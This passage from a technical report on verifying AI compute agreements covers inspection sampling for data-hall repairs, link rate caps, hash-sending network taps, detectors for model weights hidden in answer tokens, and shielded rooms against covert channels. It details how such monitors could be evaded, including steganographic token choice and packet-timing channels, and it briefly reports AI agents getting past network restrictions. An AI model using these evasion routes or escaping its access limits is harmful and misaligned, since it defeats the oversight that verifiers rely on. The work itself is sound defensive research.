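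*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 20 visits a day, the reference hall would have 7,300 a year. If the operator misused 1% of them, 73 visits would leave a violation behind. Inspectors who took apart the repaired server after 300 randomly chosen visits, about six a week, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation by the end of the year.

| Share of visits with a flaw | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
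|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is three divided by the flaw rate. Sampling is therefore much better at catching an operator that cheats often than one that cheats once. If only one visit in the year were bad, 300 checks would have a 4% chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose repairs at random, and an operator could undermine this in several ways. If it learns in advance which repairs the inspectors will check, it can cheat only during the others. The draw should therefore happen after the technician has finished and the escorts have sealed the tray. Both sides could contribute to the random number so that neither controls the result.

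Inspectors should also sample from the list of visits rather than the list of racks. The BlueLM team found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Some racks will therefore get far more visits than others for innocent reasons, which would make them especially convenient for a cheating operator. If inspectors picked racks at random, they would be no more likely to check a rack that had been opened 30 times than one that had been opened once.

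The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every flaw they check, as MIRI points out. If they recognize only a share *d* of the flaws, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With a 1% flaw rate and inspectors who recognize one flaw in five, 300 checks would find a flaw only 45% of the time, and the verifier would need about 1,500 checks to reach 95%. Repeating an inspection does not help find a kind of flaw that the inspection cannot reveal.

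Inspectors can recognize more the further they take the hardware apart. A quick look from outside could cover most of a data center but would catch only obvious violations. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal an extra drive or radio. X-rays may show changes inside a component, and cutting it open may reveal more but destroys it. MIRI's author thinks the prospect of destructive tests would deter many operators but is not sure whether inspectors or attackers would have the advantage. A limited budget is probably best spent on many quick checks and a few very thorough ones.

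### When a repair looks wrong

Legitimate repairs will also produce alarms. A technician may open the tray next to the right one, a clerk may mistype a serial number, or dirt may change how a seal looks in a photograph. If 1% of visits lead to such an anomaly, 20 visits a day will produce one inquiry every five days, or 73 a year.

Almost all of these inquiries would end in an innocent explanation. Suppose the operator cheats on one visit in 10,000 and the checks catch 90% of those cases. The verifier would then get about one real alarm every 18 months, and more than 100 false ones in the same period. Staff who have closed 100 inquiries without finding anything may investigate the next one less carefully.

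If each inquiry took a rack out of service for a day, at about $2,700 a day, the total cost would be only about $200,000 a year. The greater risk is that the two governments would argue over every inquiry. Cankaya's proposal for agreed stages of investigation would help. Inspectors could start with the photographs and the log, then reread the serial numbers, then open the server, and finally take the part away for analysis. The agreement would set a deadline for each stage so that the operator could not delay until the evidence was gone.

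The verifier should also look for patterns. If false alarms average six a month, the chance of 13 or more in a given month is less than 1%. A month like that would justify a closer look even if each case had a plausible excuse. So would several anomalies involving the same technician or supplier. But a careful operator could keep its violations rare enough to stay within the normal range.

### Fewer reasons to go in

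Reducing the number of visits would ease all of these problems. One way is to keep connected spares inside the hall, so that software can replace a failed server without anyone entering. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training cluster with four backup servers for 60 working ones. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also keeps spare machines running, and often removes a whole group of suspect machines without waiting to find out which one is at fault. This gets the job running again sooner, but it could create extra visits if technicians then inspected every machine in the group.

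At the K2 team's ratio, the reference hall would have 40 spare racks, costing $160 million. These racks would hold 720 servers, enough to replace ten a day for 72 days, but only if the software can use each spare server individually. All 72 accelerators in a rack share one very fast network, and some jobs may need a complete rack. If every failure put a whole rack out of use, the 40 spares would last four days.

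Spares are also working accelerators, and an operator could secretly run a forbidden workload on them. The verifier has to include them in its compute accounts, or have their power switched off and seal the breaker.

With fixed repair windows, people would enter the hall on fewer days. If technicians came once a week, up to 70 servers would be waiting for repair by the end of each week. An average of 35, or 0.3% of the hall, would be idle. With equipment that costs $2.4 billion and lasts four years, that is a loss of about $2 million a year. A monthly window would raise the loss to around $8 million. Four spare racks, costing $16 million, hold enough servers to cover a week of failures.

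Better software makes it easier for an operator to delay repairs, although the same parts still break. In most large training jobs, a single failure stops the whole job until it restarts. Salpekar and colleagues divide the accelerators into groups, so that when one group fails, the others keep training while it recovers. They report that this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80% for a cluster of about 100,000 accelerators.

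Manufacturers could also build spares into the parts. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) considers optical links with extra lasers that can take over when one fails. It assumes that a laser array without spares fails 100 times per billion hours. With one array per accelerator, the reference hall would have about 38 such failures a year, and the extra lasers would prevent some of them.

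Robots could take over many routine swaps. The most detailed plans are for data centers in orbit, where a technician can't simply come and replace a part. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows for 323 to 349 standard service operations per megawatt per year. Dedicated machines and supervised robots would perform these, and people would handle rare or unfamiliar faults. At that rate, the reference hall would need about 70 operations a day. The rate is a planning estimate for space and includes routine replacement of working hardware, so it is a poor guide to failure rates on Earth.

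A robot has no pockets to hide parts in and always moves in the same way, which would make unusual activity easier to spot on camera. But the operator could program it to make an undeclared swap, so the verifier would have to check its software and seal its controls. Microsoft's head of data center operations said the company was looking at robots because some new servers will be very heavy, but that it still needed people, according to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*.

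| Method | Effect on visits | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spares inside | Weeks without entry, if software can use single servers | Extra accelerators that the verifier must watch |
| Weekly repair window | Entry on one day a week, apart from emergencies | Many racks open at the same time |
| Leaving failed parts in place | None until the hall is replaced | The hall steadily loses capacity |
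| Robots | Fewer people inside, but just as many swaps | The operator controls the robot |

For a hall in normal use, a weekly repair window with a few spare racks looks like the best choice. The hall would stay almost completely sealed on the other six days.

### Microsoft's sealed data center

Leaving every failed part in place would be better still for a verifier, because nobody would break a seal. Microsoft tried this in Project Natick. In June 2018 it lowered a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container 117 feet to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to Microsoft, the cylinder held 12 racks with 864 servers, drew 240 kW and was filled with dry nitrogen. The company designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance and brought it up in July 2020.

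DCD, which counts 855 underwater servers rather than 864, reports that six failed in just over 25 months, compared with eight out of 135 in a control group on land. The failure rates were 0.7% and 5.9%, which matches Microsoft's claim of an eightfold improvement. With only 14 failures, the real advantage could be from about threefold to nearly thirtyfold.

Microsoft's researchers suspected that it helped to use nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to have nobody inside to bump into components. They had yet to test this on the recovered hardware. DCD also mentions the steady temperature outside. If keeping people out does make servers more reliable, sealing a hall would reduce the need to open it.

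Microsoft has since ended the project. Its head of data center operations told DCD that the trial had worked and the company would apply the lessons elsewhere. Experts who spoke to ITPro for *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* said it had never been a feasible option for businesses.

The results may not transfer to AI hardware. Each Natick rack drew 20 kW, less than a sixth of what a rack in the reference hall draws, and the whole cylinder drew less than two of those racks. Its servers drew about 280 W each, while an AI server with four accelerators draws around 7 kW. Many failures in AI clusters start in the accelerator's memory or circuits, and nitrogen may not prevent them. Dense racks also have coolant hoses and connectors. Problems with these rarely interrupted Meta's job, but a leak that nobody can reach might damage an entire rack.

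At Natick's rate, the reference hall would lose 36 servers a year, and more than 98% would still be working after five years. If it instead lost ten servers a day at the start and the failure rate per server stayed constant, it would lose 29% of them in the first year and have only 18% left after five. No commercial operator would accept such losses, but they might be tolerable for accelerators that an agreement required to stay mostly idle.

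An operator could test how much of Natick's advantage carries over to land by sealing one pod of eight racks, or 144 servers, and running it alongside an ordinary pod with the same workload. At the rate assumed here, the ordinary pod would have about 12 failures in three months. If sealing worked as well as it did in Natick, the sealed pod would have one or two.

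## Monitoring and capping the data links

The reference hall needs permanent data links to the outside world, even if nobody ever opens a rack. Seals and gate checks don't control the traffic in its cables, so the verifier has to limit or check what crosses each declared link.

### What the links carry

A hall that serves customers receives prompts and sends out answers all day. Files such as training data, model weights and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) also move between the hall and storage systems. The operator's staff use management links to assign jobs, install software and read chip temperatures. Other cables may connect the hall to its neighbors so that several halls can work on one job.

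Engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world "north-south" and traffic among the machines inside it "east-west". The north-south links are much easier to monitor because they carry far less data. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on these links would add less than 0.01% to the data center's upfront cost. For the reference hall's $2.4 billion of equipment, that is under $240,000.

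Cankaya explains in his system overview that the estimate assumes the links carry no more than about 100 times as much other traffic as customer traffic at full use. He lists the actual mix of traffic entering and leaving AI data centers as an open research question. An operator could answer this question for its own halls by measuring the traffic for a few weeks.

### Four ways to control a link

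The verifier first has to count the links. Inspectors would trace every fiber that crosses the boundary and seal the ends of any that the operator says are spare. Counting the links doesn't limit how much data leaves, because one fiber can carry several colors of light at once, each with its own stream of data.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. The simplest kind has a laser at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end. Cankaya suggests adding an optical isolator, a component that blocks light coming back, and leaving out any laser at the receiving end and any detector at the sending end. Fiber splitters on both sides would let an observer confirm that no signal travels the wrong way. An inbound diode lets the operator load training data without opening a route for model weights to leave. However, it would also let in a forbidden model, and a facility with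 no other link could not serve customers because it could not send answers back.

A rate cap limits how much data can cross a link each second. The operator could configure an ordinary switch to enforce it, but anyone who gained control of the switch could change the setting. A transmitter that physically cannot exceed the cap is safer, because no software on the servers can speed it up. Fortune reported in September 2026 that AI agents had repeatedly got past software restrictions on their network access that year. A verifier should therefore treat physical and configured limits as different kinds of protection.

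Content inspection is the only one of these controls that can distinguish a customer's answer from a stolen model of the same size. It is also the most intrusive, because the traffic contains business secrets and private conversations. The verifier can reduce the intrusion by collecting fingerprints of the traffic and having a small sample checked later.

| Link | Ordinary traffic | Suitable control | What could still get through |
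|---|---|---|---|
| Customer traffic | Prompts in, answers out | Tap with later checks | Small amounts of data hidden in answers |
| Storage, inbound | Training data, software, approved models | One-way device and tap | A forbidden model, if nobody checks the files |
| Management | Commands in, readings out | Very low outbound cap and tap | Short messages |
| Other halls | Training updates, shared files | Larger perimeter or very fast taps | Anything in traffic that the taps do not sample |

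### What a rate cap buys

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the link. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s and about 50 years at 5 kbit/s. A cap of 5 kbit/s would effectively prevent theft of the weights, because the model would be obsolete long before the transfer finished.

Ordinary inference needs far more than 5 kbit/s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each accelerator can produce up to 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second. At that rate, the reference hall would produce 86.4 million tokens a second.

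Chatbot services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. A hall that did this would send 138 Gbit/s. The operator could cut this to about 1.6 Gbit/s by packing the tokens tightly, since each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes at most 18 bits.

| Outbound cap | Time to send 1 TB | Share of the hall's tightly packed answers that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | All |
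| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 64% |
| 5 kbit/s | About 50 years | 0.0003% |

A cap of 5 kbit/s would allow about 280 tokens a second, a small fraction of what one accelerator can produce. Better compression would help somewhat, but the operator would need to shrink the traffic by another factor of 300,000.

A real hall would rarely run at full capacity. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that inference providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day into and out of their data centers. But even if a service sent out only 300 GB a day, a cap that allowed this traffic would also let a terabyte of weights leave in just over three days.

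A cap alone can therefore protect a large model only if the hall has very little to send. That could be true of a hall whose accelerators must stay idle under an agreement, or of a research hall that receives data through a one-way device and keeps its models inside. At 5 kbit/s, such a hall could still send 54 MB a day, which is plenty for status messages and short reports.

The cap has to apply to all outbound links together, since ten links at 5 kbit/s each would cut the 50 years to five. It also does little to protect small secrets. At 5 kbit/s, a 10 GB model would take six months to leave, and a 1 MB file describing how to train a model would take 27 minutes. If a forbidden computation produces only a one-page answer, no practical cap will keep it inside.

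### Training across several halls

Accelerators that train a model together have to combine their results regularly. In conventional training they do this at every step, exchanging a number for each weight. If two halls trained a model with a trillion weights, used two bytes for each number and combined their results every ten seconds, each would have to send 1.6 Tbit/s. With a 1 Gbit/s cap, each exchange would take more than four hours.

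Newer methods need much less bandwidth because each group of accelerators trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their results. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports cutting the required bandwidth by two orders of magnitude, with similar results, for models with billions of weights. If the same saving held for larger models, the two halls would need 16 Gbit/s for a trillion weights and 1.6 Gbit/s for 100 billion. The hall's tightly packed answers also need about 1.6 Gbit/s, so a cap at the hall's boundary that allowed full inference would also allow training at the 100-billion scale.

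Caps work better around smaller groups of accelerators. A pod of 576 would produce about 21 Mbit/s of tightly packed answers. If it helped train the 100-billion-weight model, it would still have to send an update for every weight it trained, and training the whole model would require the same 1.6 Gbit/s, nearly 80 times as much. A cap between those two rates would allow inference but severely slow the training, although an operator might still train a smaller model or combine results even less often.

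MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference in tests with AI accelerators. Scher and Thiergart had earlier suggested tentative limits based on theory alone. MIRI also notes that the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each server tray. The prototype uses programmable network processors, so a verifier would have to make sure that nobody changed their software. The limits would also need review as training methods improve.

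If the agreement permits training across halls, a low cap won't work because it would also block the permitted training. Cankaya says the parties could instead draw a larger perimeter around all the accelerators that train together, or put taps on the high-speed links between them. For inference, he thinks the perimeter could be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators.

Within a campus, the larger perimeter looks more practical. The verifier would seal the halls and the conduit between them as one facility, so the fast links would never cross the boundary. Halls in different cities are harder to enclose because hundreds of kilometers of cable may lie between them. The verifier would then need to tap the cable at both ends or require the operator to train at a single site.

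### A tap that sends only fingerprints

A network tap copies the traffic on a link. Giving the verifier this copy would expose the operator's customer data and possibly its model weights, so Cankaya proposes that the tap send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint, like the ones suggested for the camera pictures, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from it.

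When a customer sends the reference hall a question, the question and the answer cross the tapped link along with file transfers, staff logins and other customers' traffic. The tap handles all of this traffic the same way. It divides the stream into groups of network packets, calculates a hash for each group and sends only the hashes out over a separate fiber.

A splitter on that fiber gives both parties the same hashes. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could hide information, so each party records when each hash arrives. The operator keeps the full traffic and lists what each range of hashes represents, such as an answer to a particular request.

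Weeks later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends the selection as a challenge through a one-way device into a jointly controlled room inside the operator's facility. The operator has to supply the matching data. It cannot substitute a more innocuous file because it has already committed to the hashes.

The room has no other connection to the outside. It would contain at least three small computer clusters from different supply chains: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hash, then replays the computation to test whether it could have produced the traffic. A short result leaves the room only if all the clusters reach the same conclusion.

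Cankaya distinguishes several ways a challenge can fail. If the operator cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the computation or there may be a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. A disagreement between the clusters also triggers an investigation, and no result leaves the room.

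A matching hash proves only that the stored data are the data that crossed the link. An operator could send out encrypted weights, store an exact copy and pass the hash check. The replay exposes the violation, because no declared computation produces the encrypted file.

The verifier needs more challenges when stolen weights make up a smaller share of the traffic. At full capacity and with the wasteful formatting, the reference hall would send about 1,500 TB a day, so 1 TB of weights sent in one day would be about 0.07% of that day's traffic. About 4,500 random challenges that day would have a 95% chance of finding part of the weights, if each challenge covers an equal amount of traffic and the room detects stolen weights whenever it examines them. If the verifier made 4,500 challenges every day, an operator who spread the theft over a year would face the same 95% chance of detection over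 that year.

The room needs strict protection because computers that the verifier controls will handle the operator's secrets there. A machine rigged to leak those secrets could do so one bit at a time through deliberate faults. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults and to investigate if it is exceeded. The room might hold only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard this strictly than the whole hall.

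### The Oxford gateway of April 2026

The most detailed design for such a tap is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues describe in a paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The device would sit just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, and everything entering or leaving would pass through it.

Besides calculating hashes, the gateway overwrites certain fields in packet headers with random numbers. The sender can fill in these fields, such as port numbers, fairly freely, so an operator could hide messages in them. If either party chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message of its own, so each commits to a secret value before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two values to produce the numbers. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could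 carry a code.

Fiber splitters let each side compare what the other's equipment sends out with its own calculation, so neither has to trust the other's processors. A splitter is two fused strands of glass that both sides can inspect under a microscope, whereas neither could easily prove that a modern chip has no hidden functions.

Someone might still try to guess the data behind a hash. If each packet contained a single token in standard formatting, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible tokens and look up which one matched each packet. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing one hash for a larger group of packets, such as 100.

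The operator's stored copy would be large but affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators running at full capacity for a year would produce 1,260 petabytes of traffic, which would take about €22.5 million of hard drives to store. The reference hall's share would be about 540 petabytes and would cost just under €10 million to store, or roughly 0.4% of the value of its equipment. The verifier would have to store up to 86 petabytes of hashes. Both figures are based on one token and one hash per packet, so sensible formatting could cut them by several orders of magnitude.

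Some hidden channels would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate them for a cluster of 200,000 accelerators:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kbit/s | Fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fixed order set by the gateway |
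| Faked hardware failures that cut off answers | About 1 kbit a day | Watching for unusual failure rates |
| Choice of words in the answers | About 40 Mbit/s | Exact replay |

The choice of words in the answers matters most, because an attacker could use it to hide data. At 40 Mbit/s, a terabyte of weights could leave in under three days, even if every packet passed through the gateway. This estimate assumes that all the accelerators are serving customers at full capacity and that the attacker controls every answer. The design also doesn't limit information hidden in incoming prompts, so someone outside could send secret instructions to the hall.

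The gateway has not yet been built. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that processed about 39 Mbit/s, whereas the reference hall could send 138 Gbit/s. They note that most of the components already exist in faster commercial products, including taps that stock exchanges use to record trades. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That seems a good investment, since the simulation cannot show whether real hardware would resist a hostile operator.

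### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

When a model writes an answer, it usually has several plausible choices for the next token. Software picks one at random, using a starting number called a seed. A compromised server could ignore the seed and choose tokens that encode part of the weights. The answer would still read normally, but an accomplice who received it could decode that part of the weights.

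Rinberg and colleagues propose to detect this by replaying a random sample of answers with the recorded seed on a trusted server. Checking an answer is faster than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once. If the seed should have produced a different token, the server calculates the probability that rounding errors caused the difference. Such errors are common because accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order.

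Rinberg and colleagues report that, on a model with 30 billion weights, their detector limits hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could carry, which slows an attacker by a factor of more than 200. In their example, a provider has a 1 TB model and sends 1 TB of traffic a day. An attacker could steal the model in about one day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%. Even at the lower rate, if it applies to each token, a verifier that checked every token from the reference hall would get more than 8,000 false alarms a second.

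The 200-day figure also depends on the volume of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues convert the same result into about 0.1 hidden bits per token, apply it to their much busier cluster, and get 40 Mbit/s. The reference hall at full capacity would leak 8.6 Mbit/s, enough for a terabyte in 11 days. A limit on the share of hidden data must therefore be combined with a limit on the total number of tokens. If the hall could send only a twentieth of its maximum, leaking a terabyte would take more than seven months.

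Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) later tested the detector in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, setting it to raise an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly every stream of innocent answers and missed every attack by a server that did not have the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this tested only one possible alarm rule.

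Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate weak evidence over many answers. They first measure how often innocent answers differ from the replay, then look for a sustained rise above that rate. If traffic stays similar to the calibration traffic, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In tests on four models, the method detected every attack by a server without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

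A server that knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can choose to hide data only where two tokens are almost tied and an innocent mismatch would be plausible. The new method detected all such attacks on one model at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but none on another at 0.030. At 0.030 bits per token, the reference hall could leak a terabyte in about 35 days.

Each test covered only 250 answers, and stealing a terabyte this way would take hundreds of billions of answers. More data might expose the attack, but only if the attack causes more mismatches than the calibration allows for. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that slow leaks could still carry small secrets, such as a password. The experiments used models that researchers can run themselves, with up to about 32 billion weights, and nobody tested the method in a working data hall.

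### Open engineering problems

Tapping the fastest links may weaken the signal too much for the receiver to read. The tap uses a splitter to divert part of the light, and the links inside AI clusters can tolerate little loss. Cankaya says Amodo is studying whether passive splitters work on these links, which send 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. If they do, a verifier could record random samples of the traffic between pods or halls. Otherwise, it may have to rely on the slower links to the outside world and set its perimeter there.

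Making traffic reproducible is also difficult. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41% and 87% of innocent answers contained at least one token that differed in the replay. Running the replay on identical hardware and software, with requests grouped the same way, can remove these differences. Cankaya and colleagues report that the AI company DeepSeek has published software for this with supposedly little loss of speed. If every answer were exactly reproducible, the server could hide almost no data in its choice of words. The operator would have to record exactly how it ran each request, including which other requests ran at the same time.

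The packets that carry the answers vary too, because an operating system may split the same data differently each time. The operator can deal with this by storing everything it sends. But logins, job scheduling and error reports also cross the links, and Cankaya leaves open whether an operator could explain all of its outbound traffic from what came in. The agreement could allow the operator a small amount of unexplained data and enforce that limit with a low physical cap on the management link.

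The tap's own chips could also be sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can do this by slightly changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon, without adding any parts that a microscope would reveal. Cankaya reports that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cross-checking avoids the need for a jointly trusted chip, but the two sides still have to agree on what happens when their devices give different results. They also need a way to install and power the taps that gives neither side a chance to tamper with them.

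Even a perfect tap would miss any data that left by radio, sound or the power lines, although MIRI estimates that the materials to block these routes would add less than 1% to the cluster's cost. The gateway also needs faster and simpler hardware than anyone has built for this purpose. The most advanced device for cleaning packet headers is a reprogrammed commercial switch, according to Cankaya, and nobody has yet made a version with its functions fixed in the circuits.

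## Shielded rooms when the owner is the suspect

An unintended channel is a route by which information could leave the reference hall without crossing a declared link or passing a guard, such as a radio signal or a faint electrical pattern on a power line. Governments have for decades built rooms to block these channels, and many of the rules for such rooms are public. But the rules are written for owners who want to keep their secrets in.

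### How a SCIF works

The American version is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building for some of the government's most closely held intelligence. *ICD 705 SCIFs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), allows staff to process, store, use or discuss this information only in an accredited SCIF, meaning one that an official has inspected and approved. Other intelligence agencies must then accept that approval, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010).

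The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2017). They are meant to prevent accidental disclosure and emissions that reveal information, and to detect unauthorized entry. Builders must finish some types of wall from the true floor to the true ceiling, so no gap remains above a suspended ceiling. Other chapters cover doors, windows, alarms, soundproofing, and the openings for ducts and pipes in the perimeter.

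The accrediting official should get involved before anyone designs the building or orders materials. The official and the site's security manager assess the threats to that location, including who occupies the neighboring buildings. The official can accept a substitute for a standard measure if it is verifiable and at least as strong, but cannot accept an untested substitute for some equipment, such as the approved combination lock. Officials must also check prefabricated rooms, because a manufacturer's claim that its product meets SCIF standards may be wrong.

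In 2025 the government made its largest update to these standards since 2010. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) says builders now have to integrate radio shielding into the walls, ceilings and doors, and many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. According to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the government withdrew a requirement for contractors to plan their upgrades in May 2026, but version 1.5.1 of the specifications still applies and a revision is coming. Cushman & Wakefield says planning, building and accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Governments that wanted similar rooms for AI hardware would have to start well before an agreement took effect.

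### Emission security

Electronic equipment gives off weak signals that can depend on the data it is processing. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone outside a building could pick up the emissions of a computer screen and reconstruct the picture. Intelligence agencies already knew this. Their code name TEMPEST covers both the spying methods and the defenses against them. WBDG, a US reference site on building design, lists four protections: distance, shielding, filtering and masking. Distance and metal shielding weaken a signal before it reaches a spy. A filter lets electric power into the room but blocks faster signals on the same cable, and masking adds noise that makes a signal harder to read.

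Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 dB leaves one ten-billionth of it. A common benchmark is the NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (94-106, published in 1994). *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that the specification requires up to 100 dB at 10 GHz. To achieve this, builders need to shield all six sides, install special doors and filters, and treat every opening carefully.

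The barrier in the ICD 705 drawings is much weaker. It consists of foil between layers of drywall, and the foil extends only 6 to 8 inches along the floor and ceiling. In Compliance Magazine reports that, according to the manufacturer's data, the foil named in the specifications cannot provide 100 dB of attenuation above 1.5 GHz. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* notes that a government TEMPEST specialist can ask for more shielding at a particular site. A verifier therefore has to measure how well a room blocks radio signals, even if the room is called a SCIF.

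Good shielding also works much better at some frequencies than at others. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) describes a commercial enclosure that provides 100 dB or more of attenuation against radio signals up to 40 GHz, but only 20 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz.

### What AI security standards require of the building

Few standards for data centers deal with these emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls outside classified settings. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026 by the US standards agency, NIST, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the systems that manage power and cooling to a later initiative.

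The main exception is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It was written in consultation with security staff from AI companies and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

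The draft adapts ICD 705 to AI. Any system with network access to protected models or secrets must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. The zone can have windows only where safety codes require them. All its equipment must be hardwired, and every entrance must have a vestibule with interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff leave protected material in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers. The racks that handle the most sensitive model weights need their own shielded enclosures that meet NSA 94-106.

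Thiergart and colleagues leave open several questions that matter for a data hall, including whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 performance, whether to isolate a rack, a room or a building, and how to separate Red Zones that share power and cooling. They also let a company's own chief security officer accredit its facilities, and ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. Self-accreditation may be weak, but it at least serves a company that wants to protect its models, whereas a rival government could not rely on it at all.

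### Which SCIF assumptions survive

A SCIF's owner wants to keep information in and guards against outsiders. Under an AI agreement, the data hall's owner may itself want information to pass unseen. It controls the building, installed the equipment and may own the land outside.

Treating the owner as the suspect changes the technical problem as well as the politics. An honest owner's equipment leaks by accident, and the owner wants to minimize the leak. An owner who wants to cheat could deliberately install a transmitter and a receiver designed to work with it. Distance offers little protection, because the owner can put the receiver just outside the wall.

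| SCIF assumption | Does it survive? | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous enclosure weakens signals | Yes | Its own measurements of the finished enclosure |
| Supervision during construction prevents hidden devices | Yes, with the roles reversed | Its own people watching the work |
| Alarms reveal unauthorized entry | Partly | Alarms that the operator cannot silence |
| Guards will stop an intruder | Partly | Guards who do not all answer to the operator |
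| Vetted staff can work unescorted | No | Escorts, because loyalty to the operator is no help |
| Approved equipment does not transmit on purpose | No | Inspections and sensors |
| Controlled land keeps receivers away | No | Shielding that works right up to the wall |
| The owner's side can accredit the room | No | Joint or independent accreditation |

The assumptions about physics still hold when the owner is the suspect, but those about loyalty mostly do not. However, a verifier facing a covert adversary can tolerate a small leak and add more ways to detect cheating, whereas a SCIF's owner fails if one secret gets out.

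The operator still has secrets to protect, which makes the verifier's sensors a problem. A SCIF's security manager would try to keep out a microphone or radio antenna beside an AI rack. Thiergart and colleagues ban conferencing cameras and microphones from Red Zones. In Cankaya's design, the sensors would therefore send the verifier only alarms when they detect a violation, and both sides would periodically check that the sensors work as specified. The agreement would also have to limit how often alarms may sound, since a rigged sensor could send a message through their timing.

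### A limit instead of silence

In May 2026 MIRI published a proposal by Cankaya for applying these ideas to data centers. He would limit unintended channels to a few kilobits per second instead of trying to eliminate them. He expects this to be far cheaper and still enough to prevent the most serious violations.

The channels he considers include radio waves, light, sound in air or solid materials, electrical signals in power lines, and both sound and electrical signals in the cooling water. Some can be fast. In one published experiment that MIRI cites, radio emissions from ordinary computer parts carried 100 kbit/s through a 15 cm concrete wall. At that rate, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights could leave in 65 days, so the walls of an ordinary data hall are not enough.

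The limit comes from a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the highest possible data rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver and *N* is the power of the noise. A wider band or a stronger signal raises *C*, and more noise lowers it.

Suppose the verifier wants to limit a band 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s. Then log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) has to be one millionth, so *S*/*N* is about 0.0000007. The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, or 62 dB stronger.

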